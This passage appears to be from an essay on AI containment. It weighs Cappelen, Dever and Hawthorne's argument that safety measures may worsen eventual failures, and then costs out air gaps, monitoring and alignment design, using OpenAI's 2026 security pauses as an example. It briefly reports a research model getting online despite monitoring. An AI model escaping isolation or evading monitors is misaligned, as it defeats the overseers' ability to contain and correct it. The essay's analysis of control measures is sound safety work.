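Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne argue in *AI Safety* that safety measures may be dangerous because they work. They imagine watching a rock climber who is certain to fall. Four feet up, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk will help her climb higher but won't prevent the fall, so if she gets it, she will die instead of breaking a few bones.

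For AI, the argument has four premises:

- A safety failure will certainly happen at some point.
- The more powerful AI is when it first fails, the worse the outcome is likely to be.
- Safety measures mean that AI is likely to be more powerful when it first fails.
- People shouldn't do something that they expect to make things go worse.

It follows that people shouldn't adopt the safety measures. Cappelen and colleagues present this as a puzzle, because the argument seems sound but hardly anyone would accept its conclusion. They ask their opponents which premise is false. They define a failure as an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths, so the incidents of 2026 don't count.

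Cappelen and colleagues doubt that failure can be avoided by improving safety faster than the danger grows. Every safety measure depends somewhere on fallible people and devices, which limits how reliable it can become. Near-perfect safety is also much harder to achieve than damage, just as the centre of a dartboard is harder to hit than the wall. And if safety and danger keep pace with each other, danger will sometimes get ahead by chance. These are good reasons to expect failures, but calling failure certain seems too strong, because it depends on how long people go on building more powerful systems.

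Others would consider more than the first failure. Cappelen and colleagues imagine a terrorist who will attack a village of 2,000 people, then a town of 30,000, then a city of 400,000. Someone who can save only the village should obviously do so, even though the first successful attack will then be on the town. Cappelen and colleagues accept this, but reply that an AI catastrophe is less certain than the later attacks in the story, and that an early disaster might prompt people to prevent larger ones.

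Mitigation is the reply that bears most directly on air gaps, and Cappelen and colleagues count containment as an example. A net under a climber makes a fall less harmful without preventing it, so a higher fall need not be a worse one. They answer that mitigation depends on the same fallible people as other measures, and that undoing damage is harder than causing it. They also think that mitigation tends to affect when failures happen. But they concede that climbing could be a great idea with handles fixed to the cliff, which would help the climber up and also let her catch herself as she fell.

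Suppose that without isolation a disaster is certain in year two, that isolation postpones it to year six, and that the damage it would do doubles every year as AI becomes more powerful. The later disaster is then 16 times as bad, so isolation reduces the expected damage from the first disaster only if the extra four years give people more than a 15 in 16 chance, about 94 per cent, of learning how to prevent it altogether. If the damage grows by 20 per cent a year, a 52 per cent chance is enough. The value of Carlsmith's plan, in which people use the time that isolation gains to make isolation less necessary, therefore depends on how fast the danger grows and how well they use that time.

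An air gap also fits the third premise less well than chalk does. Chalk speeds the climber up, whereas isolation makes AI research slower and more expensive, so it may leave AI less powerful at any given date. The overall effect then depends largely on how the barrier changes confidence in AI's safety, because, as Cappelen and colleagues point out, AI that seems safe will attract more money and develop faster. That false comfort would spread across the industry, and no single laboratory could correct it by being careful.

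A tripwire can also give the warning that Cappelen and colleagues expect from an early disaster, without anybody getting hurt, if the developers act on it. Someone who accepted their whole argument still wouldn't have to remove the air gaps. The climber's friends could also try to talk her down, and Cappelen and colleagues mention a ban on some kinds of AI research as a possible consequence.

### What isolation costs

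OpenAI's experience in the summer of 2026 gives some idea of the expense and delay that stricter security can bring. After the break-in at Hugging Face, the company halted all work on its research computers in which a frontier model could run code or use tools that might reach the internet, then reviewed the jobs one by one to decide which could safely resume. It also paused some of its training for two weeks. In August, OpenAI wrote that meeting its new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", and many jobs involving Astra were still on hold. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company would also slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards.

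OpenAI estimates that monitoring takes extra computing power equal to roughly 20 per cent of what the monitored models use to produce their output, though the figure varies a good deal between jobs. Monitoring did not provide a complete barrier, since a research model still got online in September.

Isolation can also delay the alignment research that might one day replace it, because the researchers need to run the same models on the same computers. OpenAI tried to limit the delay by moving safety and alignment jobs to the new environments first. That is a sensible rule for any laboratory that sees isolation as a way to gain time.

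Work on first-line design also costs money, and its results are much harder to predict. Engineers know how to disconnect a building and can estimate the bill. Nobody can say how much it would cost to halve the chance that an AI's design fails, or whether any sum would be enough with present methods. Dung and Mai's table suggests that the cheap techniques fail together, and that the techniques with the fewest weaknesses are the ones companies can least afford while they are competing.

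Successfully designing a model to have good motives would protect people for longer than isolating it, because isolation ends when a company connects the model, whereas good motives would remain after release. Suppose a design has a 10 per cent chance of failing. If it fails, suppose there is a 20 per cent chance of serious harm during research, despite the air gap, and otherwise a 50 per cent chance after release. The total risk is 0.1 × (1 − 0.8 × 0.5), or 6 per cent. Halving the chance that the air gap fails reduces this to 5.5 per cent, while halving the chance that the design fails reduces it to 3 per cent. On these figures, if anyone can supply the improvement in design, a developer should be willing to pay six times as much for it as for the improvement in the air gap.

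In *Six Thoughts On AI Safety*, a 2025 post on the blog Windows on Theory, the computer scientist Boaz Barak argues that AI safety will need many layers, and he expects no single insight to provide it. He argues that developers should always spend a fixed and sufficiently large share of their computing power on safety research, monitoring and protective measures. He would put detection ahead of prevention, quoting a colleague's remark that alarms, rather than locks, keep burglars out of houses. He thinks that monitoring a model may eventually take more computing power than running it, which would make OpenAI's 20 per cent a small share by comparison.

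Whether an air gap is worth its cost depends mostly on how bad the harm would be. In the first example, the air gap lowered the risk by eight percentage points, but by only one when a common cause weakened it. If the harm would cost 1,000 times as much as the air gap, the expected benefit is 80 times the air gap's cost without the common cause and ten times with it. A developer who fears a catastrophe should therefore pay for even a poor air gap, provided that having it doesn't make the design worse. With the common cause, an increase of little more than one percentage point in the chance that the design fails would cancel the whole benefit.
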